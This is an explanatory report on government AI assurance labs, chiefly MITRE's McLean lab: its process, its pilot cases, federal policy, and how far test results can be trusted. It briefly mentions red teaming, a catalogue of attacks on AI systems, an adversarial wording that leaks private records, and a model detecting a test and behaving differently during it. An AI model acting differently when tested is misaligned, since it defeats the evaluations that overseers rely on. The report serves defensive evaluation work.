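# AI assurance labs for government: what a facility for discovering and managing AI risk can do

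## What is an AI assurance lab, and why was one needed?

An AI assurance lab is a facility where staff examine AI systems that someone else has built. They look for ways a system could fail or do harm in the job its owner intends for it, and they help the owner decide whether to use it and on what conditions. The leading example is the AI Assurance and Discovery Lab in McLean, Virginia. MITRE, a non-profit company that does research and engineering for the US government, opened it on 25 March 2024. Federal agencies were to be its first customers, and MITRE (2024) announced at the opening that private companies could soon bring systems too.

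The typical customer is an agency that wants to use an AI system it did not build and cannot evaluate. A benefits office, for example, might consider buying software that reads claim files and drafts a decision on each. The vendor built the software on another company's language model, which the office cannot inspect, and tested it on files from outside the office. If the software mixes up two claimants, the office is responsible for the error.

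MITRE decided to build its lab because people kept asking its staff for "one-off" assessments, according to Miles Thompson, the robotics engineer who was to head the lab, in Bloomberg's *Mitre Opens Lab To Test U.S. Government’s Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A one-off assessment tends to be wasteful because the assessors choose the risks, find the test data and build the tools from scratch, and much of what they learn stays in one client's file. A permanent lab can reuse the tools and lessons for the next client.

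This is a supplier's account of the demand for its own service, and Thompson put no number on the requests, but other evidence is consistent with it. Federal agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, nearly 70% more than a year earlier, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. (Part of that increase came from changes in reporting, as NASA went from 18 uses to 425 mostly because it began to report research projects.) Agencies had plenty of written advice, but Ward, Stanley and colleagues, in *The AI Assurance Landscape (v1.0)*, found no standard approach among the more than 50 frameworks and over 500 reports recently produced. As late as March 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that federal guidance did not make clear how agencies should evaluate and audit AI systems that process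 sensitive information, according to Collins (2026) in *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*.

### Assurance and its neighbours

*AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris and colleagues, 2024), which sets out MITRE's method, defines AI assurance as the work of finding the risks in an AI-enabled system, judging how serious they are and dealing with them. The work lasts for the system's whole life cycle, and its aim is a system that "operates effectively to the benefit of its stakeholders". An AI-enabled system is a product or service that contains an AI model, together with its other software, equipment, users and setting.

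"Life cycle" means that the work ideally starts during development and continues after deployment, when the software, the data or the users' habits may change. "Effectively" widens the idea of risk. Safety engineers usually worry about injury and loss, but Robbins and colleagues also count a system that does its job badly without hurting anyone. The work produces information for a decision, and some of the people concerned may still refuse the risk that remains.

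Several narrower words sit close to assurance, and people often mix them up. An electric kettle shows the differences:

- Testing means running a thing under set conditions and recording what happens. A technician boils the kettle 5,000 times and notes when the switch fails.
- Evaluation means judging the results against a purpose. A nursery school reads the technician's figures, looks at the length of the cord, and decides whether the kettle suits a kitchen with small children in it.
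- An audit compares what an organisation does with what its rules require. An inspector visits the factory and checks that workers really do pull every 200th kettle off the line, as the manual says they must.
- Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product or process meets stated requirements. The body allows the maker to print a safety mark on the base of the kettle.
- Accreditation is a formal finding that a laboratory or certifier is itself competent to do its work. A national accreditation body checks the technician's training and instruments before shops rely on the results.

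Assurance, as MITRE uses the term, combines testing and evaluation with remedies for the problems found and monitoring afterwards. Official approval to deploy a system is separate from assurance. Robbins and colleagues describe separate roles for testers, regulators who authorise deployment based on the evidence, and monitors who watch the system once it is in use. One organisation may hold more than one of these roles.

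### Why assess the system and not only the model?

A system can fail even when its model scores well on its own. In the benefits office, a scanner might drop a page, the search step might fetch the file of another claimant with the same name, or a clerk with sixty files to clear might approve the summaries without reading the originals. Testing the model alone would reveal none of these failures. A mediocre model, however, may do little damage if a simple check later in the process catches its mistakes.

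Robbins and colleagues want assessors to test each component separately, then the components together, then the system with its users, and then the system in working conditions. They add that the general risks of a general-purpose model may already be well understood while its risks in a particular mission are not. The setting also determines how much scrutiny a system needs. In FedScoop's *MITRE launches lab to test federal government AI risks*, Thompson compared Netflix's film recommendations, where an error does little harm, with air traffic control, where the consequences could be dire.

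Government speakers at a closed summit in June 2024 also broadly agreed that assurance should cover a particular use of AI and not merely a model, according to MITRE's *AI Assurance* (2024). The summit drew more than 150 people from over 20 agencies. MITRE hosted it, wrote the summary and had just opened a lab for this kind of work, so the agreement is weak evidence, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

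A finding about how one office uses a system may be of little use to the next office, while a good test of a widely used model helps everyone who buys it. The summit's panelists asked how to scale up assessments of particular uses, and warned against making them prohibitively expensive. Agencies probably need both shared tests of the models and closer work on the uses where a mistake would matter most.

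### What MITRE is, and what an FFRDC may do

A vendor would hesitate to show its product to a competitor, and an agency cannot freely share confidential records. MITRE's claim that both can trust it rests largely on the federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) it runs. An FFRDC is a research body that the government finances and an outside organisation operates, under rules that limit its other work. Gallo (2026) counts 41 in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a report for Congress. Because contractors run the centers, many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply, which makes it easier to recruit specialists.

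MITRE runs six, according to NCSES's *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026), the official register. Their main sponsors are:

- the Department of Defense
- the Federal Aviation Administration
- the Treasury and its tax service, with three co-sponsors
- the Department of Homeland Security
- the Department of Health and Human Services
- the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency.

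The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's rulebook for purchasing, covers FFRDCs in section 35.017, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*. The section lets an FFRDC see government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary data, that an ordinary contractor would not. An FFRDC may also work for agencies other than its sponsor when the private sector does not offer the work. Its contract can run for up to five years at a time, and the sponsor can renew it after a review.

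In return, an FFRDC must act in the public interest, stay free of organisational conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. It may not use its special access to compete with private companies for federal research contracts. According to MITRE (2025), it also may not manufacture products.

Gallo notes that the ban on competing covers the FFRDC but not the parent organisation or the parent's subsidiaries. MITRE is the parent of its six centers, so the ban does not automatically cover the company's other work.

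### Four kinds of facility

MITRE's lab represents one way of organising this work. Other facilities also examine AI, for different clients and with different questions.

A lab run by a public-interest contractor works mainly for the agency that will use the AI system. MITRE's lab has room for 50 people on site and 4,000 remotely, and staff can rearrange its space to imitate a particular workplace. They evaluate language models, watch people work with AI systems, and do red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave.

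A government testing institute is a public body that focuses on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The United States has CAISSI, a center within NIST (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025 and then CAISI until autumn 2026), and Britain has the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI. Under agreements with developers, they can test a model before its release, when nobody yet knows all the ways customers will use it.

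A sector lab serves one industry. In healthcare, it might test a tumour-detection tool on scans from hospitals that weren't involved in developing it, because patients and equipment vary between hospitals. Robbins and colleagues hope that MITRE's lab will be a blueprint for sector labs.

A private verifier is a company or non-profit that checks AI systems for developers or buyers. If a government licenses or designates a verifier to check systems against set requirements, that verifier is called an independent verification organization, or IVO.

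### What federal policy asks of agencies

MITRE opened its lab while federal rules on AI were growing stricter. NIST had published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations, in January 2023. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed NIST to develop standards for red teaming. In March 2024, within days of the lab's opening, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memo M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety.

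President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. On 3 April 2025, OMB replaced the earlier memo with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which directs agencies to adopt AI faster but still requires testing. The new memo merges the two older categories, rights-impacting and safety-impacting, into "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. In July 2025, the administration's AI Action Plan called for an "evaluations ecosystem", including NIST guidelines to help agencies evaluate AI for their own missions.

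M-25-21 is the memo that counts for agencies today. For each high-impact use, an agency must:

1. test the AI before deployment and plan for the risks
2. write an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who took no part in the development must review
3. monitor the AI after deployment
4. train the people who operate it
5. keep suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
6. offer affected people a human review and, when appropriate, an appeal
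7. give users and the public a way to send feedback, where appropriate.

The testing duty applies even if an agency cannot see the code, the model or the data. The agency must then find another method, such as putting questions to the service and observing the answers, or sending test data to the vendor, which runs the test on its own product and returns the results. None of the seven practices requires an agency to use an outside lab. An agency can meet the duty through a lab like MITRE's, or do the work itself if it has capable staff.

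Much federal AI falls outside these practices. Intelligence agencies do not have to follow them, and the memo does not cover AI within national security systems, although MITRE named national security among the main fields for its lab. In a separate memo of June 2026, the president urged national security agencies to adopt AI faster (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). Small pilots are exempt under certain conditions, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual practices in writing.

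Much then depends on what an agency calls high-impact. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably does not qualify, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Customs and Border Protection took a mobile identity tool for travellers off its high-impact list without giving a reason, and deleted the risk entries it had filled in, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*.

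Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the practices or stop using the AI. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance records for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, but a few other agencies appear to have missed the deadline entirely, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

The Treasury's inspector general for tax later examined five high-impact uses of AI at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* reports that two had no documented impact assessment and four had no record of data-quality testing. The sample is small, and the missing records do not prove that the data went untested. Staff told the inspectors that they had checked the data and found it fit for use. The IRS agreed to finish the impact assessments by November 2026.

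## How does MITRE's lab assess a system, and what have its first cases found?

The main product of MITRE's lab is an assurance plan, a document that sets out a system's risks, the evidence on each, the remedies, and the monitoring the system needs after deployment. A client should therefore have a record of what was checked to show inspectors, which the IRS lacked for several of its AI uses.

According to MITRE's *AI Assurance & Discovery Lab*, the staff take on systems at any stage, from an idea to a system already in use. When the lab opened, MITRE announced that agencies could also use it to work out what to require of a system they have yet to build or buy, or to check someone else's plan for reducing the system's risks.

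### The rooms, the software and the computers

Two rooms in the lab's adaptable space have instruments for observing people as they use an AI system, according to MITRE slides (2024). For a benefits office, for example, lab staff could set up a claims desk, give clerks invented files, and record how often the clerks open the original documents before approving the AI's summary.

The software for such experiments is the Human-Centered AI Test Harness, which runs in a web browser. It records what users do on screen, links those actions to the behaviour the researchers want to study, and collects the users' own views.

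The lab tests language models in a separate environment called SIREN (Secure Integrated Research Environment). Staff can build a small version of a client's application there and test it before anyone relies on it. They focus mostly on language models connected to other tools, such as a search engine for the client's documents. For these systems, it helps to measure separately whether the search found the right document, whether the answer reflects that document, and whether the model made anything up. If the client has no test questions, staff can generate artificial ones.

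The lab also has several guides and libraries, which Robbins and colleagues describe:

- The AI Assurance Knowledge Base is a searchable collection of metrics, datasets, methods and tools, with pointers to earlier investigations.
- ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, with countermeasures for each. More than 100 organisations help to shape the countermeasures.
- The AI Red Teaming Guide covers how to plan an attack on a system, carry it out, report it, and then help the defenders fix the weakness.
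- A tool for purchasing staff reads vendors' replies to a request for information and picks out the ones most worth pursuing.

The lab can use two general MITRE computing clusters and the Federal AI Sandbox, a supercomputer in Ashburn, Virginia. In August 2024, MITRE said the Sandbox had 248 H100s, Nvidia chips used to train and run AI models. MITRE's *Pioneering the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the same number for March 2026, along with 9 petabytes of storage. The Sandbox can do about a quintillion low-precision calculations per second and can hold controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret.

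The lab shares the Sandbox with all of MITRE's federal sponsors. Much of the Sandbox's purpose is to train new models for government work. The lab's published cases depended more on cameras, altered images and human participants than on this sort of computing power.

### The four steps

Robbins and colleagues based their process on existing standards for risk management and machinery safety. They want a client to finish all four steps before deployment and repeat them until the remaining risk is acceptable. The table shows how the steps fit with the lab's tools.

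| Step | What goes in | Who takes part | Main lab tools | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discover assurance needs | The client's documents and AI policies, and known problems with similar systems | The client and the lab's interviewers | Risk Discovery Protocol, map of assurance needs | A report on the client's priorities, and the first parts of the plan |
| 2. Characterise and prioritise risks | The list of needs and the details of the system's design | Lab staff and experts in the client's field | Rating scales, risk matrix | A ranked list of risks |
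| 3. Evaluate risks | The ranked list and a test plan | Testers, developers and users | Experiment rooms, test harness, SIREN, red-teaming guide | Evidence on how likely and how harmful each risk is |
| 4. Manage risks | The evidence and the client's tolerance for risk | Engineers, administrators and product managers | ATLAS countermeasures, plan templates | Remedies, a record of the remaining risks, and rules for monitoring |

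The case MITRE has documented best is a hospital robot. A clinician sends the robot to a patient, and it finds the room, confirms the patient's identity, measures vital signs with a camera, saves them in the medical record and returns to its starting point. MITRE says it bought a general-purpose robot but wrote the navigation and measurement software itself. The lab was therefore assessing MITRE's own system, although it usually examines systems that others have built.

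### Step 1: Discover assurance needs

An assurance need is a quality that a system must have before people can reasonably rely on it, such as accuracy or privacy. The lab's staff look for these needs in a structured interview. *Risk Discovery Protocol for AI Assurance (v1.0)* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) sets out the interview in detail, including the questions to read aloud, so that someone with little background could run it.

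The client answers some questions by email and sends in documents. The interview then has four phases, which Ward and colleagues recommend spreading over two or, ideally, three sessions:

1. **Understand.** The client describes the problem it wants to solve, how far the system has come, what type of algorithm it uses, and where people interact with it.
2. **Identify.** The client names its own concerns, notes any that it has already resolved, and considers what might go wrong if more people used the system.
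3. **Discover.** The interviewer shows the client a map of 66 assurance needs in 11 categories. They look for needs that the client has missed, and they compare the system with similar ones.
4. **Prioritise.** The client ranks the needs, then rates how likely and how severe the harm would be if nobody dealt with them. It does this for the system as it is now and again for the system as it should be at deployment.

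The client talks about its concerns before it sees the map, which probably makes it easier to learn what worries that client in particular. The map then helps the client identify concerns it hasn't thought of. For example, a benefits office might arrive worried about wrong decisions and realise during the interview that it has no way to explain a refusal to a claimant.

To make the map, Ward and colleagues collected about 50 frameworks and took most of the concepts from the ten most comprehensive. They separated ideas that others had lumped together, such as security and resilience, and merged ideas that went by different names. They then checked the map against a random sample of the remaining frameworks until they had nothing left to change. They did most of this work in early to mid-2023, so the first version could easily miss concerns that have become prominent since.

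This step produces a Priority Report, which lists the main risks and recommends what to do about them. A client can stop there. Robbins and colleagues say the report was useful by itself in the pilots because it let people deal with problems early.

As of October 2024, the interview still relied heavily on experts and manual work. In the third phase, the interviewer was supposed to consult a repository of past clients' cases, but Ward and colleagues described the repository as a future effort that would grow as more clients took part. The lab therefore still lacked an important way to pass lessons from one client to the next.

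For the robot, the team wrote down who would do what and described the system while engineers were still building it. The team found some needs that a conventional safety review might have left out. For example, nurses may stop using a robot that wastes their time, even if it doesn't injure anyone. Patients also have to be willing to let the robot into the room and let it measure them.

### Step 2: Characterise and prioritise risks

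The staff now estimate how severe each risk is, how likely it is, and how much of it the client can tolerate. These are rough judgements based on reference works, expert opinion and early tests. The staff combine the ratings in a risk matrix, which ranks harms that are both severe and likely highest. They need to know the design in detail at this point because a fault that is common in one design might be nearly impossible in another.

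The client's mission also affects the ranking, because the same error can be trivial in one job and serious in another.

In the pilots, Robbins and colleagues found that a single fault can cause several kinds of harm, and several faults can lead to the same harm, each with its own likelihood. For example, a robot that gets lost might only waste ten minutes, or it might delay the measurement that would have shown a patient was getting worse. If staff gave "getting lost" a single score, they could easily overlook the rarer and more serious outcome.

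The team decided that many of the robot's risks were unimportant. It was most concerned about two hazards:

- **Misidentifying the patient.** The robot could save one person's vital signs in another person's record, and a doctor might then give the wrong treatment.
- **Getting lost.** This would usually do less harm, mainly by delaying care or wasting time, but the team expected it to happen often.

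### Step 3: Evaluate risks

How thoroughly the staff test a system depends on how developed it is and what the client needs to decide. If the system is still an idea, they might show future users a paper mock-up and watch how they react. If an agency is about to buy it, the staff should measure the risks properly, using the client's own data or artificial data, and people who do the relevant job. They can also host the system at MITRE for the tests.

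The requirements have to be specific enough to test. "The robot should navigate reliably" is too vague, but "the robot should reach the right room on at least 99 of 100 trips" gives the testers something to measure. (MITRE has not published the robot's actual requirements.)

The robot's first evaluation supported the ranking, so the team went on to look for remedies for the two main hazards.

### Step 4: Manage risks

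A client can reduce a risk, avoid it by dropping the feature that causes it, or share or transfer it to another party. Any remaining risk has to be within acceptable limits, and someone should document it. Remedies may be technical, but an agency can also restrict access to sensitive data or train its employees. The staff then need to test the system again, because a remedy can cause new problems.

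To avoid misidentifying patients, the team gave the robot several checks that hospitals already use, such as reading the patient's wristband and confirming their name and date of birth. A measurement would then go into the wrong record only if several unlikely failures happened together.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that each of three checks misses one error in 100. If the misses are independent, only one error in a million will get past all three. But if a confused patient says yes to the wrong name, they may well say yes to the wrong date of birth too, and both checks will fail. The benefit of adding checks therefore depends on how independent they are. Robbins and colleagues describe the failures as independent but give no measurements.

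To address the risk of the robot getting lost, the team added a second positioning system that checks the robot's own estimate of where it is. Robbins and colleagues compare the system to an indoor GPS.

The team then repeated the process on the completed robot and identified 58 risks. (The longer account by Robbins and colleagues puts this list after the redesign, although MITRE's slides suggest it came before.) The new parts could fail in new ways, and the team had designed the robot so that these failures would not cause harm. The team tested the robot offline, in simulation, in physical trials and with human participants. It concluded that the risks were adequately controlled and listed further improvements.

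This case shows clearly how the steps fit together, but it's hard to tell how much safer the robot became. MITRE has not said how many trials it ran, how many people took part, or how often the robot confused patients before and after the changes. The people who judged the risks to be under control also worked for the company that wrote the robot's software.

### What an assurance plan contains

The staff fill in the assurance plan as they go through the steps, and the client should keep updating it for as long as the system is in use. Robbins and colleagues divide the plan into 13 parts. Four cover the management of the work:

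- the assurance activities that this system needs
- the time and resources for each activity
- the people who carry out the activities and approve the results
- the client's own AI policies and how they affect the work.

Three describe the system:

- the problem, the proposed system, its intended uses and their expected effects
- the needs and requirements, with reasons
- the risk assessment.

The other six are meant to keep the system in order after the assessment:

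- how people will record and share information about assurance
- how they will keep track of the correct versions and settings
- what they must do before changing the system, and which changes call for a new assessment
- how they will handle reports of problems, and how quickly
- who will monitor the system, and how
- which tests show that the system meets its requirements.

If the benefits office's vendor replaced the language model in its software with a newer one, the list of versions would show that the office was no longer using the system the lab tested. The rules on changes would specify which tests to repeat before clerks continued using the software. Without a plan, the office might not notice the change until the drafts started to look different.

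Someone has to do this work after the lab's staff leave. Robbins and colleagues think the office that buys a system is usually best placed to create the plan with the vendor, but they expect responsibility to move between organisations over the system's life. An agency's contracts would need to state who pays for monitoring and who has to report a change.

MITRE's team wrote these protocols for the robot, including a rule that someone must review each change and run automatic tests before it takes effect, but did not put them into practice during the pilot. The robot case therefore provides no evidence on whether a plan keeps a system safe after months of use, staff changes and several software updates.

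### The other pilots

The robot was one of five pilots that MITRE ran to test whether its process could work. The others were an AI-enabled microscope, a biometric system, a policy search tool and a course-of-action recommender. Robbins and colleagues call the pilots "lightweight, rapid investigations". They published their account in June 2024, about three months after the lab opened, so the pilots either were short or began before the opening. All public information about the results comes from MITRE.

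**The microscope** is the clearest example of the lab examining another organisation's product. A company had added AI to a microscope to make cancer diagnosis faster and more accurate. The microscope overlays the AI's results on the image of the tissue sample.

The lab's team studied what pathologists, the doctors who examine such samples, commonly do with a microscope. It then wrote software to alter the images in ways that might happen in everyday use. It varied:

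- the focus
- the lighting
- chromatic aberration, which is colour distortion caused by the lenses
- vignetting, a dark ring around the edge of the image that can hide cells.

These changes caused problems in identifying potentially cancerous cells, according to MITRE. The lab gave the company a report on the risks and possible remedies, and suggested refining the technology further before anyone used it in a clinic.

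This result seems useful because the company learned about a specific weakness before patients were exposed to it. The company could then train the AI on poorer images or add a warning when the picture is out of focus. But almost any image-recognition system will fail if the picture is blurry enough. To judge how serious the weakness was, a hospital would need to know how strong the distortions were, how often they occur in real clinics, and how many more cells the system missed. MITRE hasn't published those figures, the company's name, or what the company did with the advice.

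**The biometric system** is probably the same case as the identity-verification review in MITRE's slides. Airports and other facilities use this technology to check passports and driving licences and to compare the holder's face with the photo. The lab identified several potential risks:

- The equipment might not capture documents and faces consistently.
- Face verification might work better for some demographic groups than for others.
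- People might not be able to find out how the system reached its decision.
- Operators might expect too much or too little of the system, and so rely on it too heavily or hardly use it.

The review also found that systems for checking documents are vulnerable to falsified data. For high-security uses, MITRE suggested that these systems look up records in an online database. A forger can make a licence look genuine, but it's usually much harder to put a matching record into the issuing authority's database.

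Some of these risks were already known, and researchers had reported uneven accuracy in face recognition for years. A buyer would mainly want to know how large the differences are in a particular product at a particular checkpoint, but MITRE gives no error rates and names no products. The published review is more useful as a list of questions for a vendor than as evidence about any vendor's system.

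**The policy search tool and the course-of-action recommender** appear from their names to be software that finds passages in policy documents and software that proposes what to do next. MITRE has not published separate findings on either. Robbins and colleagues mention that in one pilot, which they don't identify, the designers hadn't captured enough knowledge of the field in which people would use the system, so its outputs had limited validity. They give this as an example of a problem that staff are unlikely to find by looking up a metric in the knowledge base, and it supports their view that assessors need to talk at length with the developers and the people who know the work.

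The pilots provide reasonable evidence that MITRE's staff can apply the process to quite different systems and find problems worth fixing. They provide much less evidence that the process is repeatable, which is how Robbins and colleagues describe it. Two teams could test this by assessing the same system separately and comparing their lists of risks. MITRE does not appear to have published such a comparison, or one between its process and an ordinary safety review. Robbins and colleagues call the science of AI assurance "nascent" and acknowledge significant gaps in applying its tools quickly to specific uses.

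MITRE spoke more confidently about the lab in public. At the opening, Cedric Sims, a senior vice president, promised clients an "objective, independent analysis" to complement their own testing, according to MeriTalk. The microscope case fits that promise fairly well because the lab told a company that its product needed more work, but the robot case doesn't fit because MITRE was on both sides of the assessment.

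### What has the lab done since 2024?

The lab still seems to be operating. In February 2026, MITRE's page about the lab described its services in the present tense. In April 2026, the web page for the paper by Robbins and colleagues presented the lab as the leader of MITRE's AI assurance work. MITRE's year-end newsletter, *That's a Wrap, 2024* (2024), included the lab's opening among the year's highlights but gave no results.

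Ariel Kapusta of MITRE, who helped write the 2024 paper on the four-step process, also worked with the Defense Department's AI office on another approach to assurance. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents that approach, which is intended to help the department adopt AI faster while dealing with the technical, security and ethical problems that make people hesitate.

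There appear to be no published cases from the lab after those in the August 2024 slides, and no public client list, full report on any client's system, or measurement of whether clients had fewer failures afterwards. The lab may well have done more than is public, since agencies often have good reasons to keep their systems' weaknesses confidential. But an agency deciding whether to use the lab has little evidence beyond MITRE's own descriptions and whatever former clients will tell it privately.

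The closest thing to a later case is a set of AI assurance pilots run by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency for medical research. NIH (2026) reports that its partners included several universities, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Massachusetts General Hospital and MITRE, which operates the health department's FFRDC. NIH does not link the pilots to the lab in McLean, so they can't count as results from that lab.

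The pilots were mainly about what makes assurance difficult for medical researchers. NIH found that researchers lacked clear standards and shared tools, so they often built their own and spent a lot of time repeating others' work. MITRE opened its lab because of a similar problem with one-off assessments. NIH and MITRE recommended creating CORAL, a shared lab for medical research that would work on real research projects and turn the lessons into guides, benchmarks and test methods for other researchers.

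## Which tests can a lab run, and what does a result prove?

In the third step of MITRE's process, the lab's staff evaluate the risks they have ranked. They can draw on seven main methods. If the benefits office brought in its claims software, these are the questions each method could help to answer:

| Method | Question for the benefits office | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark on held-out data | How often does the software get ordinary claims right? | Share of correct answers on files the developers never used |
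| Altered inputs and simulation | Does it still work with poor scans or missing pages? | Drop in accuracy as conditions get worse |
| Comparison between groups | Does it make more mistakes for some claimants than for others? | Error rate for each group |
| Red teaming | Can someone make it fail on purpose? | Attacks that work, and the effort they take |
| Human-in-the-loop experiment | Do clerks catch its mistakes? | Share of wrong drafts that clerks approve |
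| Documents and interviews | Did people build and manage it carefully? | Ratings against a list of good practices |
| Monitoring and incident sharing | Does it keep working after deployment? | Failures over time, and reports from other users |

### Benchmarks on held-out data

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with known answers. The cases are "held out" if the developers did not use them to build or tune the system. This matters because a model can partly memorise its training data, and would then score better on familiar cases than on new ones.

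For the benefits office, staff might take 500 closed claims, ask experienced caseworkers to agree on the right decision for each, and compare the software's drafts with those decisions. Private files are safer than a public benchmark because the vendor's language model may have been trained on the benchmark, and staff usually can't find out. Artificial files avoid privacy problems, but they only contain the difficulties their makers thought of.

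Small benchmarks can easily mislead a buyer. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that controls robots and other machines, warns that the difference between 60% and 70% success over 20 trials, which is only two trials, may just be noise. Even with 50 trials, a system that succeeds 38 times (76%) could plausibly have a true success rate as low as 64%. An agency comparing two vendors therefore needs to know the number of trials as well as the scores.

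An average also gives a misspelt street name the same weight as a wrongly refused benefit, so staff should count serious errors separately. They hope to find none of the most serious ones.

### How much does a clean run prove?

Suppose the software drafts 300 decisions without mixing up two claimants. The office can calculate how high the failure rate might still be, but it cannot conclude that the rate is zero.

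Call the true failure rate p. If the trials are independent, the chance that all n of them succeed is (1 − p)^n. The staff look for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. It is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
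|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 29,956 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

*Physical AI* gives the bounds for 20 and 50 trials, and *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, gives those for 299 and 2,995. The last row follows from the same formula.

Lowering the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many trials. If the office handles 200,000 claims a year, a 1% failure rate would mean 2,000 mix-ups, and 300 clean trials can't rule out a number close to that. To lower the bound to 20 mix-ups a year, the staff would need about 30,000 clean trials, each with an answer someone has checked.

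If the software fails once in 300 trials, the upper bound on its failure rate rises to about 1.6%. The staff would then need about 473 trials with no more than one failure to support "below 1%".

The 95% describes the reliability of the method. If a lab ran 299 trials on each of twenty systems that all fail 1% of the time, it should expect about one of them to pass without a failure. Staff should decide what failure rate they can accept before they see the results. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, set a tolerance of 20% before testing the protocol for false alarms on 20 components where there was nothing to find. The protocol raised no false alarms, which put the upper limit on its false alarm rate at 13.9%, so it passed. The paper adds that this does not guarantee anything about kinds of component outside the test.

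Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean run should change someone's mind. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, compares two possibilities: the harm occurs at a certain rate, or at half that rate. The example is a benchmark of 520 prompts, the size of a public test set called AdvBench:

- If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run makes the higher rate about 14 times less likely relative to the lower one.
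- If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, someone who started out thinking that both were equally likely would still give the higher rate a 44% chance after a clean run.

A test run with no failures is good evidence against common failures, which should have shown up, but weak evidence against rare ones, because such a run is likely whether or not they exist. Kaur calculates that if the higher of two possible failure rates is below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure could not halve the odds that it is the true rate.

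Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough to test for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The arithmetic is sound, but as Kaur acknowledges, nobody has good measurements of how rare the catastrophic harms are. A lab that worries about them needs other evidence, for example that a safeguard blocks the harm even if the model fails.

### When does the bound fail?

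The formula assumes that the trials are independent and come from the conditions of real use. If either assumption is false, the bound can be badly wrong.

The most common problem is probably that the test cases differ from the real ones. Suppose all 300 test claims were typed, but a tenth of the office's claims are handwritten, and the software mixes up claimants in a fifth of those. The real failure rate is then at least 2%, even though the test found no failures and the formula gave an upper bound of 1%.

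Trials are also not always independent. If staff run 30 files ten times each, the 300 results may amount to only about 30 independent trials, which would put the bound near 10%. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials may have the same problem because they share a setup or an operator.

The people or programs that score the results can also miss failures. If they catch only half of them, 300 trials with no recorded failures support an upper bound of 2% on the failure rate, rather than 1%.

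An adversary breaks the assumption completely by choosing the inputs. If one wording in a million makes the software reveal another claimant's records, ordinary users will almost never hit on it and random testing would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Kaur points out that a harm rate depends on the model and also on how testers choose the inputs, how they score the outputs, and what sort of attacker they have in mind.

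Finally, the bound applies to the system that the staff tested. If the vendor replaces the language model, the earlier trials were of a different system, so strictly speaking the count of trials restarts. Smaller changes can matter too. According to *Physical AI*, even changing how often a robot updates its controls alters the system under evaluation.

More trials of the same kind would not solve these problems, nor would they help if a model can detect a test and behave differently during it. A finding should therefore come with an evaluation boundary, which is the version, use, users and conditions it applies to. For the benefits office, this might be "the March version, on typed housing claims in English, with trained clerks checking each draft".

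### Altered inputs and simulated conditions

Staff can look for weaknesses outside ordinary conditions by taking cases the system handles correctly and changing one thing at a time. MITRE's team did this when it blurred and darkened microscope images. For the benefits office, staff might fade the scans, remove a page, or add a second claimant's file with the same name. Because nothing else in the files changes, any drop in accuracy probably comes from the alteration.

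Making test conditions worse gradually helps a lab find the point at which a system starts to fail. If the lab can report that accuracy drops sharply below 150 dots per inch, rather than just that the software fails on bad scans, an office can set a minimum quality for its scanners. Simulation lets staff test conditions that are rare or dangerous in real life. For example, they can test a hospital robot in a thousand simulated blocked corridors before it encounters one on a ward.

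The same approach can test a safeguard. *R-BED* recommends running otherwise identical tests with the safeguard off and on, then comparing the worst plausible result with it on to the best plausible result with it off. Suppose the office adds a check that compares the claim number on every page, and the staff plant 100 mixed-up files:

1. With the check off, 60 of the files lead to a wrong draft, so the true rate is plausibly as low as 51%.
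2. With the check on, none do, so the true rate is plausibly as high as 3%.
3. Dividing 3% by 51% gives about 6%. A cautious office would assume that up to 6% of the errors still get through, although the check caught all of them in the test.

Many systems have several safeguards, like the hospital robot's identity checks. If two checks each miss one error in 100 and the misses are independent, both will miss only one in 10,000. Without evidence of independence, *R-BED* allows for the worst case, in which both checks miss the same errors and the combined rate is still one in 100. Staff can narrow the range between these rates by testing both checks on the same difficult cases, such as a confused patient who agrees to any name.

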